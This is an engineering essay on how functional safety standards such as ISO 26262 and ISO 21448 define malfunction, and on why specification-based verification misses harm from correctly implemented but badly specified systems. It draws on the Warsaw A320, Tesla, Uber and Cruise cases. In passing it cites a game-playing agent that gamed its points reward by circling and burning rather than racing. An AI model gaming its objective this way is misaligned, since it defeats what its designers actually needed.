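# Limits of specification-based functional safety for machine-learned systems

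## How functional safety standards define malfunction

Functional safety is the branch of safety engineering that deals with malfunctions in electrical and electronic control systems, such as a boiler's pressure cut-out that fails to trip or a brake controller that locks a wheel. Engineers decide whether a system has malfunctioned by comparing its behaviour with a specification, which is an explicit, checkable statement of what the system must do across a whole class of inputs. This method has been used for a long time in factories and more recently in cars. It is difficult to apply to machine learning because a learned component gets its behaviour from data, and often nobody has written down in full what the component should do.

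IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the parent standard for functional safety. Its second edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), has seven parts. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, calls it probably the most widely accepted generic standard for functional safety and traces its roots to the process industries. Committees have since adapted it for machinery, nuclear plants and electric drives. IEC (2022) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and functional safety as the part of safety that depends on equipment "operating correctly in response to its inputs", so applying the definition requires specifying what counts as correct operation.

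ISO 26262 defines malfunction for road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published it in 2011 for passenger cars. The second edition, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO, 2018), added trucks, buses and motorcycles, and ISO has listed it for revision since July 2024. Compliance is voluntary, but the standard has some legal force. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, points out that a carmaker in Germany can escape liability by proving that the state of technology at delivery made a defect impossible to avoid or notice. Experts consider ISO 26262 a more or less complete record of that state for functional safety.

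### The chain of definitions

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer, and William Widen, a legal scholar, wrote out the core terms of the 2018 edition as a stack in which each definition leans on the next. In Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, the terms that matter most are these:

- **Harm** is physical injury or damage to persons.
- **Risk** combines the probability of harm with its severity.
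- **Unreasonable risk** is risk that people judge "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts".
- A **hazard** is a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour of the item, "item" being ISO's word for the vehicle function or system under analysis.
- **Malfunctioning behaviour** is "failure or unintended behaviour of an item with respect to its design intent".

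Functional safety is then the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems.

ISO 26262 counts a potential source of harm as a hazard only if a malfunction causes it, and it defines a malfunction as a departure from what the designers meant the system to do. An injury from electronics that did exactly what their designers intended therefore involves no hazard in the standard's sense, though it would in everyday speech. Koopman and Widen likewise conclude that the approach rests on an unstated assumption that a system that perfectly implements its design intent will be safe.

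### From a braking function to a safety goal

Automatic emergency braking shows how engineers put the definitions to work. A radar and a camera watch the road ahead. Software divides the gap to the nearest object by the closing speed, which gives a time to collision. Suppose the manufacturer has settled on this rule: when the time to collision drops below 1.5 seconds and the driver has not reacted, brake hard. (The 1.5 seconds is an illustrative figure.)

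Work begins with the *item definition*, which describes the function from the outside: its normal behaviour, its limits, and its interfaces with the rest of the car and the surroundings. The braking rule first appears in this description.

The next phase is the *hazard analysis and risk assessment*. Analysts list the ways the item could malfunction and consider each malfunction in a range of driving situations. Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, carried out this phase in full for the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. They took each command that the brake controller can issue and asked what would happen if the controller issued it unprompted, too strongly, too late or for too long. In one malfunction, the controller raises the pressure at all four wheels although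 neither the driver nor any other system has requested braking. They called the hazard "unintended vehicle deceleration". For the risk assessment, they drew up 201 driving situations that differed in speed, road surface, road geometry, manoeuvre, traffic and the presence of pedestrians.

The bad case for emergency braking is easy to picture. A car is doing 120 km/h in heavy motorway traffic with nothing in its way, and the brakes slam on. Analysts rate such an event on three scales, and a plausible rating looks like this:

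| Scale | Range | Unwanted hard braking on a busy motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal) | S3: the car behind runs into the back at high speed |
| Exposure | E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability) | E4: cars spend much of their time in such traffic |
| Controllability | C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible) | C3: the driver behind has almost no time to react |

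The three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which sets how rigorous development must be. ISO supplies a lookup table, but Schildbach's shortcut is to add the three numbers, provided that none of them is zero. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, the most stringent level; 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower is labeled "quality management", which requires only ordinary good engineering. Unwanted braking scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, the only combination that reaches D. Becker and colleagues also assigned ASIL D to unintended deceleration.

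The exposure rating measures how often the car is in the situation, not how often the fault occurs, so a potentially fatal hazard can receive a modest level. Becker and colleagues rated a failure of stability control during a hard evasive manoeuvre at high speed S3 and C3, but the result was only B because drivers seldom make such manoeuvres (E2). The ratings also require considerable judgement. For another hazard, unintended propulsion, one analyst on the team chose C2 and another C3 for the same stretch of motorway driving, and they never reached agreement.

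For each hazard, the engineers then write a *safety goal*, a requirement on the whole vehicle, and assign it the hazard's ASIL. The goal for unwanted braking reads: "Prevent unintended vehicle deceleration under all vehicle operating conditions." Becker and colleagues specified that this covers any unrequested braking and any deceleration that exceeds the request by more than a set margin. They left the margin to manufacturers but gave 0.2 g (about 2 m/s²) as an example.

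### Down one side of the V and up the other

A safety goal gives a programmer nothing to code, so engineers refine it level by level. Becker and colleagues derived 198 functional safety requirements for the brake system and its parts from their eight goals. For emergency braking, one strand of the refinement might run as follows, with illustrative numbers again:

1. *Safety goal (ASIL D).* Prevent unintended vehicle deceleration.
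2. *Functional safety requirement.* Detect a faulty braking request and bring the car into a safe state before the fault can cause an accident. The safe state here is emergency braking switched off and a warning to the driver.
3. *Technical safety requirement.* A second processor calculates the time to collision independently and compares its result with the first.
4. *Software safety requirement.* The braking request stays at zero unless the time to collision has been below 1.5 seconds for three consecutive cycles of 20 milliseconds. If the two processors differ by more than 0.2 seconds, the software withdraws the request within 100 milliseconds.

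A tester can check the last of these requirements at a desk. If the gap is 60 metres and the closing speed is 30 metres per second, the time to collision is 2 seconds and the software must not brake. If the gap is 42 metres at the same closing speed, the time to collision is 1.4 seconds and the software must request braking in the third cycle. Each requirement inherits the ASIL of its parent, or the highest ASIL among its parents if it has several.

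Engineers draw this process as a V. The left arm runs down from the item definition through the goals and requirements to the bottom, where the hardware and software are built. The right arm runs back up through tests of single units, assembled components and finally the whole vehicle. Each level on the right tests the requirements set at the level opposite it on the left.

*Verification* means checking whether a piece of work meets its specification, for example whether the code does what the software requirement demands and whether that requirement faithfully refines the technical one above it. *Validation* means checking whether the specification itself is right. In ISO 26262, safety validation comes near the top of the right arm, where engineers examine whether the safety goals are adequate and whether the finished vehicle achieves them. Becker and colleagues sketched such tests for their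 deceleration goal. A car travels at 100 to 130 km/h while its driver brakes lightly or not at all. The testers inject a fault, such as a stray signal on the car's internal network that mimics a braking request, and the brake system must detect the fault, brake only as much as is appropriate and alert the driver.

### Random and systematic faults

Functional safety standards address two kinds of fault. Ron Bell, a former chair of the IEC's working group on functional safety, describes *random hardware failures* as physical faults that arise at random times, for instance from wear. *Systematic faults* are mistakes people make when they specify or design a system, and they stay hidden until a particular combination of conditions triggers them.

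Random failures have rates, so engineers can set a limit on them. These rates are measured in FIT, where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours. Schildbach gives the target for ASIL D as 10 FIT, which would come to four failures a year in a fleet of a million cars that each drive 400 hours a year. Designers meet such targets with better parts, self-tests and duplicate components.

Software does not wear out. A mistake in the braking code is present in every car from the first day, so a failure rate means little. Duplicating the software does not reliably solve the problem either because, as Schildbach notes, independent teams that write the same program tend to make the same errors. The remaining option is disciplined development. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) state the underlying principle that enough rigour in development brings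 the remaining risk from software failure down to an acceptable level. They count 83 software methods in ISO 26262, from coding guidelines to ways of deriving test cases, and the ASIL determines how strongly ISO recommends each one. This work produces a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use.

### Where engineers question the braking rule

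Systematic faults include mistakes in specifications, so the process catches some unsafe braking rules. If a software requirement has 15 seconds where the technical requirement has 1.5, a reviewer who compares the two will see the error. But if 1.5 seconds is itself a bad choice, the reviewer can check it against each level up the left arm of the V and still find no conflict. The goal at the top forbids *unintended* deceleration, deceleration under the manufacturer's own rule is intended, and there is no higher requirement to check the rule against.

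The rule does get some scrutiny. An analyst who finds that drivers cannot cope with a false alarm at 120 km/h has a reason to ask for a limit on how hard or how long the system may brake. During validation, engineers should check whether an extra 2 m/s² of braking is harmless to the traffic behind. According to Salay and Czarnecki, the safety case must include an argument that the lists of hazards and safety requirements are adequately complete. In each case, though, the engineers have a malfunction in mind and are asking how bad it would be.

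Suppose the radar picks up an echo from a steel sign gantry over the motorway. The gantry counts as "the nearest object" because the rule makes no exception for gantries. When the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds and both processors compute the same result, the car brakes hard with nothing in its path, even though the system has met every requirement on the list.

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the companion standard for hazards without a fault, states that the ISO 26262 series "assumes that the intended functionality is safe". The definition's wording does leave room to call braking for a gantry unintended behaviour, since the designers never meant the car to do it, and ISO 21448 grants that such shortcomings could be classed as systematic faults. However, testers cannot test against intentions that the designers did not write down.

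The first edition stated this limit more explicitly. In the scope, ISO (2011) stated that the standard "does not address the nominal performance" of electronic systems, with examples including brake systems and adaptive cruise control. ISO removed the sentence in 2018 but still limited the scope to malfunctioning behaviour, so the standard's coverage changed very little.

Two government studies show what functional safety covers in practice. In the brake analysis, Becker and colleagues assumed that neighbouring systems work properly and left out failures inside them that lead to a wrong braking request. The brake system is expected to detect a stray signal that imitates a request as a fault, but to carry out a real request from an emergency braking system that has misjudged the road. *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications* (Becker, Nasser and Brewer, 2020) applied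 ISO 26262 to driver assistance on city buses, where passengers stand and wear no seat belts. A failure that makes the bus brake harder than its set limit falls under functional safety. Choosing a limit at which passengers stay on their feet is a design consideration, which the study placed outside the scope of ISO 26262.

### Why the approach worked for airbags and stability control

For a long time this omission caused few problems. Schildbach calls the safety of the intended function trivial or of minor relevance for traditional systems such as airbags and stability control. ISO 21448 exempts existing systems of this kind because engineers already have well-trusted ways to design and check them.

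Electronic stability control shows why. Its job is to keep the car pointing where the driver steers. From the speed *v*, the angle of the front wheels *δ*, the wheelbase *L* and a constant *K* that engineers measure for each model of car, a textbook formula gives the rate at which the car ought to be turning:

*r* = *vδ* / (*L* + *Kv*²)

A stability controller compares how fast the car is turning, as measured by a sensor, with how fast the driver is steering it to turn. If the two rates differ too much, the controller brakes individual wheels until they agree. This is nearly its whole task, and it involves a handful of physical quantities with known ranges. When Becker and colleagues analysed the stability function, they needed only three variables: whether the driver is braking (two states), whether the car is turning too much one way or the other (three) and what other systems are requesting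 (four). These make 24 combinations, few enough to check one by one. An airbag controller has a similarly narrow job. It must detect a crash from a few sensor signals and fire the airbag in time. Both systems also had a human driver to fall back on, who could still steer and stop the car if a faulty stability controller was switched off.

In the same analysis, Becker and colleagues also treated the driver as a controller who presses the brake pedal when braking is needed. A driver may brake for many reasons, and they considered it impractical to go through them all, so they assumed a competent driver and used a single yes-or-no variable for whether the driver perceives a need to brake. That simplification is sensible for a brake system. An emergency braking system, however, has to determine from radar echoes and camera images whether braking is needed, and a fully automated car has to do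 so all the time.

Nobody has managed to write that judgement out as rules, so engineers use learned components, parts of a system whose input-output behaviour they fit to data instead of programming it. To build one that recognises pedestrians, they collect many camera images and have people label each one "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". They then take a general-purpose mathematical function, today usually a neural network, with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training program runs the images through the network, uses a formula called the loss to measure how far its answers are from the labels, and adjusts every parameter in the direction that reduces the loss. After many rounds, the network gives the right label for most of the training images and, if training has gone well, for most new images of a similar kind. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like at any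 stage, yet Salay and Czarnecki observe that on the left arm of the V, engineers are supposed to start from a complete statement of each component's safety requirements.

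## How correct software causes harm when its specification is wrong

Even if engineers had a complete statement of what a component must do, the gantry problem would remain. The braking rule was explicit and the software followed it, but the car still braked unnecessarily. Accidents of this kind are older than machine learning. Aviation and the process industries have decades of records of systems that met their specifications and still hurt people.

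### Needs, specifications and behaviour

When people say that software "works", they may mean that it does what they need or that it does what its engineers specified. In the braking example, drivers need a car that brakes for things it would otherwise hit, but the engineers specified the 1.5-second rule. Under the gantry, the car's behaviour meets the specification but not the drivers' need.

Some notation makes this exact. For a situation *x*, let *N*(*x*) be the set of actions that would be acceptable to the people affected, *S*(*x*) the set of actions that the specification allows, and *b*(*x*) what the system does. Verification asks whether *b*(*x*) lies in *S*(*x*). Safety depends on whether *b*(*x*) lies in *N*(*x*). A pass on verification guarantees safety only if

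*S*(*x*) ⊆ *N*(*x*) for every situation *x* that the system will meet,

which means that the specification never allows an unacceptable action. Testing the software against the specification cannot establish this, since *N* plays no part in the test. Validation should establish it, but nobody has *N* written down, so engineers have to judge one situation at a time, and they judge the situations they think of.

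The condition can fail because the specification requires the wrong action, as it does under the gantry, or because it sets no requirements for the situation. In the second case, *S*(*x*) contains every possible action, so anything the system does meets the specification.

AI safety researchers draw the same distinction under other names. Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of the AI company DeepMind set it out in a 2018 blog post, *Building Safe Artificial Intelligence*. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain the terms with a robot that has to move a mug:

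| | Term in AI safety | Emergency braking | Robot with a mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people need | Ideal specification | Brake for things in the car's path | The mug arrives in time and nothing breaks |
| What engineers specified | Design specification | Brake hard below 1.5 seconds | A formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness or a wrong final position |
| What the system does | Revealed specification | Brakes for a gantry | Whatever people observe once the robot is in use |

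Safety engineers call the difference between the need and the specification the *semantic gap*.

Functional safety and machine learning use the word "specification" somewhat differently. In machine learning, the design specification is usually an objective function, a formula that scores performance during training. Unlike the braking rule, it does not give a tester a list of required outputs. But a system can satisfy either kind of specification in a way its designers never wanted. Rudner and Toner mention a boat in a racing video game whose training rewarded points. The boat learned to circle endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly setting itself on fire, because circling earned more points than finishing the race.

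Safety engineers noticed the overlap within weeks. Alexander (2018) pointed out in *AI and safety*, a post to one of their mailing lists, that the gap between ideal and revealed specifications is not restricted to machine learning, "or even to software".

### How often the specification is to blame

The best-known figures come from HSE's *Out of control* (2003), a booklet from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE took 34 incidents involving control systems and assigned each one a primary cause, according to the stage of the system's life at which things went wrong. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the percentages, and the counts follow from them:

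| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Specification accounts for 15 of the 34 incidents (44%), three times as many as design and implementation, the stage at which programmers write the code. Engineers often quote the 44% as a general rule, but the sample doesn't support that. Even if HSE had drawn the incidents at random, 15 out of 34 would be compatible with a true share of about 29% to 61%. HSE also wanted cases that would teach readers how to prevent obvious defects, and such cases may not be typical. The analysis dates from the first edition of 1995, and HSE reprinted it unchanged in 2003 because it considered the lessons still valid.

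Hindsight also makes any count like this less reliable. After an accident, someone can nearly always write a requirement that would have prevented it, and the original specification then looks inadequate for lacking it.

In *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems*, Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, contrasts accidents that begin with a failed component with a broader class in which the components may all work. She argues that reliability and safety are different properties. A reliable component does what its specification requires, but whether anyone gets hurt depends on its surroundings. Her example is a gun, which is as reliable in an empty desert as in a crowded shopping centre but more dangerous in the shopping centre. Making it more reliable would not make the shoppers safer.

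Software shows the effect of a wrong specification clearly because it cannot break in the way a valve can. Leveson says that in the hundreds of software-related accidents she has studied over 40 years, she has not found one in which programmers wrongly implemented requirements that were correct, complete and safe. If she is right, testing and formal proof address the smaller part of the problem, since both check software against its requirements. HSE's figures are less one-sided, as it attributed five incidents to design and implementation. Leveson's claim is also hard to disprove, because hardly any real requirements document is complete, and an accident involving a plain coding error doesn't count against her claim if the requirements were incomplete.

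Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in December 1999. Sensors in the lander's legs could give a brief false touchdown signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. Engineers knew about the signal, but the software requirements left it out. The software, which the programmers had built as the requirements described, most probably stored the false signal and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

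Leveson also observes that most accidents with a computer in control start when the controller's representation of the world is wrong, so it issues a command that would suit a different situation. The error can come from a broken sensor, from poor recognition of what a working sensor delivers, or from a rule that infers the state of the world from the wrong signs. In the last case, it is hard to separate problems of perception from problems of specification.

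### The Warsaw landing of 1993

Three systems slow an Airbus A320 after touchdown. Spoilers rise from the wings and press the aircraft's weight onto its wheels, thrust reversers turn the engines' airflow forwards, and the wheel brakes do the rest. Spoilers and reversers are dangerous in the air. In 1991 a reverser deployed in flight on a Boeing 767 over Thailand, and all 223 people on board died. The A320's software therefore released the systems only under conditions that stood for "the aircraft is on the ground":

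- The reversers required compressed shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs, and it took a load of at least 6,300 kg to compress one.
- The spoilers required the same, or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both legs.
- The wheel brakes required the wheels on both legs to turn faster than 80% of a reference speed.

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Earlier flights had reported wind shear, and the crew flew about 20 knots faster than the recommended minimum for the aircraft's weight. A tailwind added to their speed over the ground. The right wheels touched down 770 metres from the start of the runway, and the left wheels touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then, only the right landing gear carried weight, water on the runway kept the wheels from spinning up properly, and the brakes did not respond when the pilots pressed the pedals.

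The spoilers and reversers stayed locked for those nine seconds. The wheel brakes took effect only after 13 seconds, according to *The A320 Accident in Warsaw*, a synopsis by RVS computer scientists at the University of Bielefeld. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots (133 km/h), hit an earth bank and caught fire. One pilot and one passenger died, and 51 people suffered serious injuries.

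The software would have passed a test against its specification, because it kept the reversers shut while one leg was uncompressed and the wheels were turning slowly, as required. The sensor readings were also correct, since the left shock absorber was uncompressed. The mistake was using two compressed shock absorbers as the criterion for deciding whether an aircraft has landed. Leveson used the accident in her 2011 lectures to argue against the assumption that accidents come from component failures.

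The logic was only one cause of the accident. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, worked through the flight data because he found most of the debate too qualitative to show which effects mattered. In his account, the excess speed, the aquaplaning and the slow spin-up of the wheels all contributed. On a dry runway, at a lower speed, the same rule would probably have caused only an unnoticed delay of a second or two in braking.

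Designers also cannot fix a rule like this by making it more or less strict. AIB Denmark's *Final Report A320 (CS-TNV), Copenhagen Denmark, 8 April 2022* (2024) describes an A320 that bounced on landing. The captain had selected reverse thrust just before touchdown, and the reversers opened as soon as the wheels took weight. He then decided to take off again and pushed the levers forward just as the left wheels bounced back into the air. Airbus explains that each engine's control unit calculates a "ground" or "flight" status from the two landing gear legs when the levers leave the reverse position. Without weight on the wheels, the software would not stow the left reverser. The crew briefly lost control, narrowly stayed on the runway and came round to land on one engine.

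The accident summary *A320, Copenhagen Denmark, 2022* reports that engineers tested the reverser on the aircraft and again at the manufacturer's, and found no relevant faults. Airbus procedures require a crew to stop once it has selected reverse thrust, and the control logic was adequate only for pilots who followed them.

### Tesla's rolling stops

At Warsaw everyone wanted the aircraft to brake. Tesla's recall of January 2022 concerned a behaviour that the manufacturer did want. FSD Beta, the company's driver assistance software, could take a car through an all-way stop, an intersection at which every approach has a stop sign, without stopping. The conditions appear in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037*, the official filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA):

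1. The driver's profile settings enable the function.
2. The car is approaching an all-way stop.
3. It is travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
4. The software detects no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
5. It detects no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. Visibility is sufficient.
7. Every road into the intersection has a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

The specification was clearer and more explicit than most requirements documents. When all seven conditions held, the car rolled through the intersection without stopping. A tester who recreated those conditions would have expected this, and a car that came to a complete stop would have failed the test.

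The recall affected 53,822 vehicles (NHTSA, 2022). In *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, Tesla acknowledged that entering an intersection without a full stop may make a collision more likely, but said it knew of no crashes or injuries. This made the recall unusual, since Koopman and Widen observe that NHTSA normally ties a safety defect to a pattern of losses. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, disputed even the risk, writing that "there were no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 mph and went on only if the view was clear (Insurance Journal, 2022). Yet Tesla wrote in its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, that it had "decided that a defect" related to safety existed. No part was broken, so Tesla withdrew the requirement through a software update that switched the function off.

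Of the four cases, this is the closest to a pure specification problem, but perception still affects how dangerous the rule was. Conditions 4 and 5 refer to what the software *detects*, so they can be met when the cameras miss a cyclist. A full stop gives the cameras and the driver another second or two to find that cyclist. The traffic law can therefore be seen as including a margin for perception errors, and Tesla's rule removed part of that margin.

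Musk's defence has some basis, because many careful people roll through empty intersections, and a model trained on recordings of their driving can learn to do the same without anyone programming it. A year later, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* covered other FSD Beta manoeuvres that "could potentially infringe upon local traffic laws or customs", such as leaving a turn-only lane to drive straight on. Observing such behaviour is not enough to tell whether engineers specified it or the model learned it from data.

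### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had done, and two features of its design stand out.

The software predicted each road user's path partly from its type, but it made no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crossing. It also had a deliberate delay. When it detected a sudden emergency, it held back hard braking for one second to recheck the hazard and give the human operator a chance to take over. Uber's engineers added the delay because they worried about false alarms, and the same concern is why unwanted braking is rated an ASIL D hazard. After that second, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise,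 the software would sound a warning and slow the car gradually.

The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h). It was then some 110 metres away from her, and braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it in under 30. But the software kept reclassifying her, switching between vehicle, "other" and bicycle, and each time it discarded her previous positions and so lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. It calculated that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. The one-second delay left only 0.2 seconds, at which point a warning sounded. The car struck her at 39 mph (63 km/h). Braking at 7 m/s² for the full 1.2 seconds would have cut the speed to about 40 km/h, ignoring the time brakes need to build up pressure.

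The software made a perception error, since it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. But the NTSB connected that error to the specification, because she was crossing outside a crosswalk and the design did not allow for pedestrians who do that. A check of the delay against its specification would also have passed, since the delay lasted one second, as intended. The specification did not cover people who cross in the middle of a block, so no test derived from it would have included one.

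A human operator was also supposed to be watching the road. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause (she had been looking at her phone) and listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues) uses the crash as a worked example of how hard it is to trace responsibility through such a system. It attributes this to two features of AI in particular. It is hard to guarantee what a black-box component will do, and it is hard to define exactly where the system is supposed to operate, as on a street where people cross wherever they like.

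### Cruise's pull-over after a collision

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had designed its cars to stay where they were after some collisions and to pull over out of traffic after others. Pulling over makes sense because a robotaxi that stops in its lane becomes a hazard itself. Koopman and Widen cite 74 reports by San Francisco's fire department of robotaxis getting in the way of emergency crews.

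On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but struck her and stopped. Its software then classified the impact as a side collision, which triggered a response to pull over. The software had lost track of the woman, who lay under the car, and the car dragged her about 6 metres (20 feet) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

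In this case, whether the software passes a check depends on which part the tester checks. The part that chose the response did what it should after a side impact, but the part that classified the impact got it wrong. Cruise described staying put as the desired response in its recall filing, so by the company's own account the car departed from its design intent, and an ISO 26262 engineer could reasonably call that a malfunction.

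The specification was still defective, because one misclassification was enough to make the car move with an injured person under it. Koopman and Widen, who describe the case without naming Cruise, call it "highly problematic" to move a vehicle before locating a pedestrian it has just struck. A rule against doing so would have kept the car still despite the misclassification, because the software did not know where she was. They add that the company tried to present the crash as a freak event nobody could have foreseen. The exact sequence may well have been unforeseeable, but a person trapped under a car after a collision is a familiar danger.

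### Whether "design intent" already includes safety

A defender of ISO 26262 could argue that the standard already covers these cases. Systematic faults include mistakes in specifications, such as a braking rule that is dangerous on a wet runway. The standard also defines malfunctioning behaviour in terms of "design intent", not "specification". Airbus surely intended its aircraft to brake after landing, and Uber surely intended its cars to avoid hitting people. If design intent includes such obvious purposes, the systems in Warsaw and Tempe malfunctioned, and functional safety has no gap here.

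ISO's definitions count against this reading, though it is a natural one and ISO itself accepts that the shortcomings covered by ISO 21448 could be considered systematic faults. In that standard, ISO defines "intended functionality" as "specified functionality", and it describes ISO 26262 as dealing with faults that cause a deviation from it. A note adds that intended behaviour is what the developer considers nominal given the inherent limitations of the technology. Braking for gantries could therefore count as intended if developers know that their radar cannot tell a gantry from a lorry and sell the system anyway. These definitions do not strictly fix what "design intent" means in ISO 26262, because they belong to the companion standard. However, they show how the committee responsible for ISO 21448 understood the division between the two standards, and they fit its statement that ISO 26262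 assumes the intended functionality to be safe.

The broad reading also makes "a system without malfunctions is safe" true by definition. If the intent behind every system includes causing no unreasonable harm, then any unreasonably dangerous behaviour is a malfunction. The claim therefore doesn't help an engineer decide what to test.

Tesla's rolling stops pose a different problem because they are not a malfunction even on a generous reading of the developer's intent. The company wanted the behaviour and specified when it should occur, and its chief executive defended it in public. The rolling stops would count as a malfunction only if they were judged against someone else's intent. Koopman and Widen give a related example of a driving automation system whose users repeatedly crashed into stopped or crossing vehicles. The manufacturer maintained that its design intent was for the driver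 to avoid such collisions. As long as the manufacturer defines the intent, it can reduce the number of malfunctions by narrowing what it intends the system to do.

ISO 26262 uses an outside standard, "valid societal moral concepts", to determine which risks are unreasonable. It applies only to how much risk from a malfunction people will accept, not to whether there is a malfunction.

For the Warsaw, Tempe and San Francisco cases, it is more useful to ask which engineering activity would have found the problem beforehand than whether to call it a "malfunction", which is mostly a question of wording since nobody defends what the systems did. The usual methods for systematic faults would have missed the problem in the Warsaw logic. A duplicate sensor on the left leg would have registered the same uncompressed shock absorber. A second computer, programmed independently from the same requirements,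 would also have kept the reversers shut. Reviewers who traced the code back to the requirements would have found that the two agreed, and a higher integrity level would have added more reviewers.

Hazard analysis would have done better, because analysts who list the ways a function can go wrong will ask what happens if the spoilers deploy too late, and will see that the aircraft may run off the runway. The same process could have raised questions about Uber's one-second delay. But the analysts' next step is to look for faults that could make the spoilers late, and in Warsaw there was no such fault. To find the problem, somebody had to imagine a fast landing on one landing-gear leg in standing water, and then ask what an aircraft with no faults would do.

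Koopman and Widen find no explicit requirement in ISO 26262 to consider risks other than those from malfunctions. ISO similarly describes the measures against hazards that arise without a fault as specific to ISO 21448, under which engineers search for traffic situations that make a fault-free system dangerous. The dispute is therefore about methods, and sometimes also about terminology.

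## The standard for hazards without a fault: ISO 21448

ISO 21448 began as a provisional specification in 2019, and ISO published it as a full standard in June 2022. It deals with the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise because a system's specification or technical abilities are inadequate. The 2022 edition applies to emergency braking and similar systems and to every level of driving automation, from Level 1, where the car helps with steering or speed, to Level 5, where it drives itself everywhere.

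### A hazard no longer needs a malfunction

ISO 21448 takes its definition of a hazard from ISO 26262 but replaces "malfunctioning" with "hazardous" and "of the item" with "at the vehicle level". It defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm caused by the hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level". Hard braking under a sign gantry at 120 km/h can therefore create a hazard even if both processors agree and the software has passed every test.

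On its own, the new wording is circular because it explains a hazard by "hazardous behaviour", a term the standard's vocabulary does not define. Engineers have to define the term for each function, and in a note on acceptance criteria ISO suggests using physical parameters. For example, a team working on emergency braking might decide that unnecessary braking is hazardous if it exceeds 3 m/s² for more than half a second. The team would base these figures on what following drivers can cope with, so it would be judging the car by its effect on traffic rather than by its designers' intentions.

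ISO calls the causes of such behaviour *functional insufficiencies* and distinguishes two kinds. An *insufficiency of specification* is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. One example in the standard is an adaptive cruise control whose following distance is incompletely specified, so the car drives too close to the one in front. Another is a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it. A *performance insufficiency* is a technical limitation, such as a camera's range or a processor's speed. In the notation of the previous section, the specification is insufficient if *S*(*x*) allows an action outside *N*(*x*) in some situation *x*. With a performance insufficiency, *S*(*x*) may be right, but the car cannot meet it.

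Performance insufficiencies and insufficiencies of specification are often hard to tell apart. In an ISO example much like the gantry, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. ISO classes this as a performance insufficiency, but one could equally blame a rule that made the car brake for the nearest object, with no exception for signs. The diagnosis determines whether engineers look for a better radar or rewrite the rule.

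The boundary between ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 is also unclear. In *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025) at the Dutch research organisation TNO assign gaps in the vehicle-level specification to ISO 21448 alone but describe an overlap between the standards at the component level. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises separate standards for creating extra work, because engineers have to keep two sets of activities and documents consistent. But ISO 21448 fills a gap for learned components. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), ISO 26262 covers the insufficiencies of AI components inadequately, while ISO 21448 explicitly includes them.

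### From a triggering condition to an injury

Insufficiencies can stay harmless for years. ISO uses the term *triggering condition* for the circumstance in a traffic scenario that activates one. For the gantry, the whole chain might look like this:

1. *Triggering condition.* Just before the top of a hill, the car points slightly upwards and its radar beam hits a steel gantry.
2. *Functional insufficiency.* The radar cannot measure height, so it cannot distinguish a gantry from a stationary vehicle.
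3. *Output insufficiency.* The radar reports an obstacle in the car's lane. (This is ISO's term for an inadequate output from a single component.)
4. *Hazardous behaviour.* The software acts on the report and the car brakes hard.
5. *Hazardous event.* A lorry is following close behind, so the braking can now hurt someone.
6. *Harm.* The lorry driver cannot stop in time, and the collision injures the people in the car.

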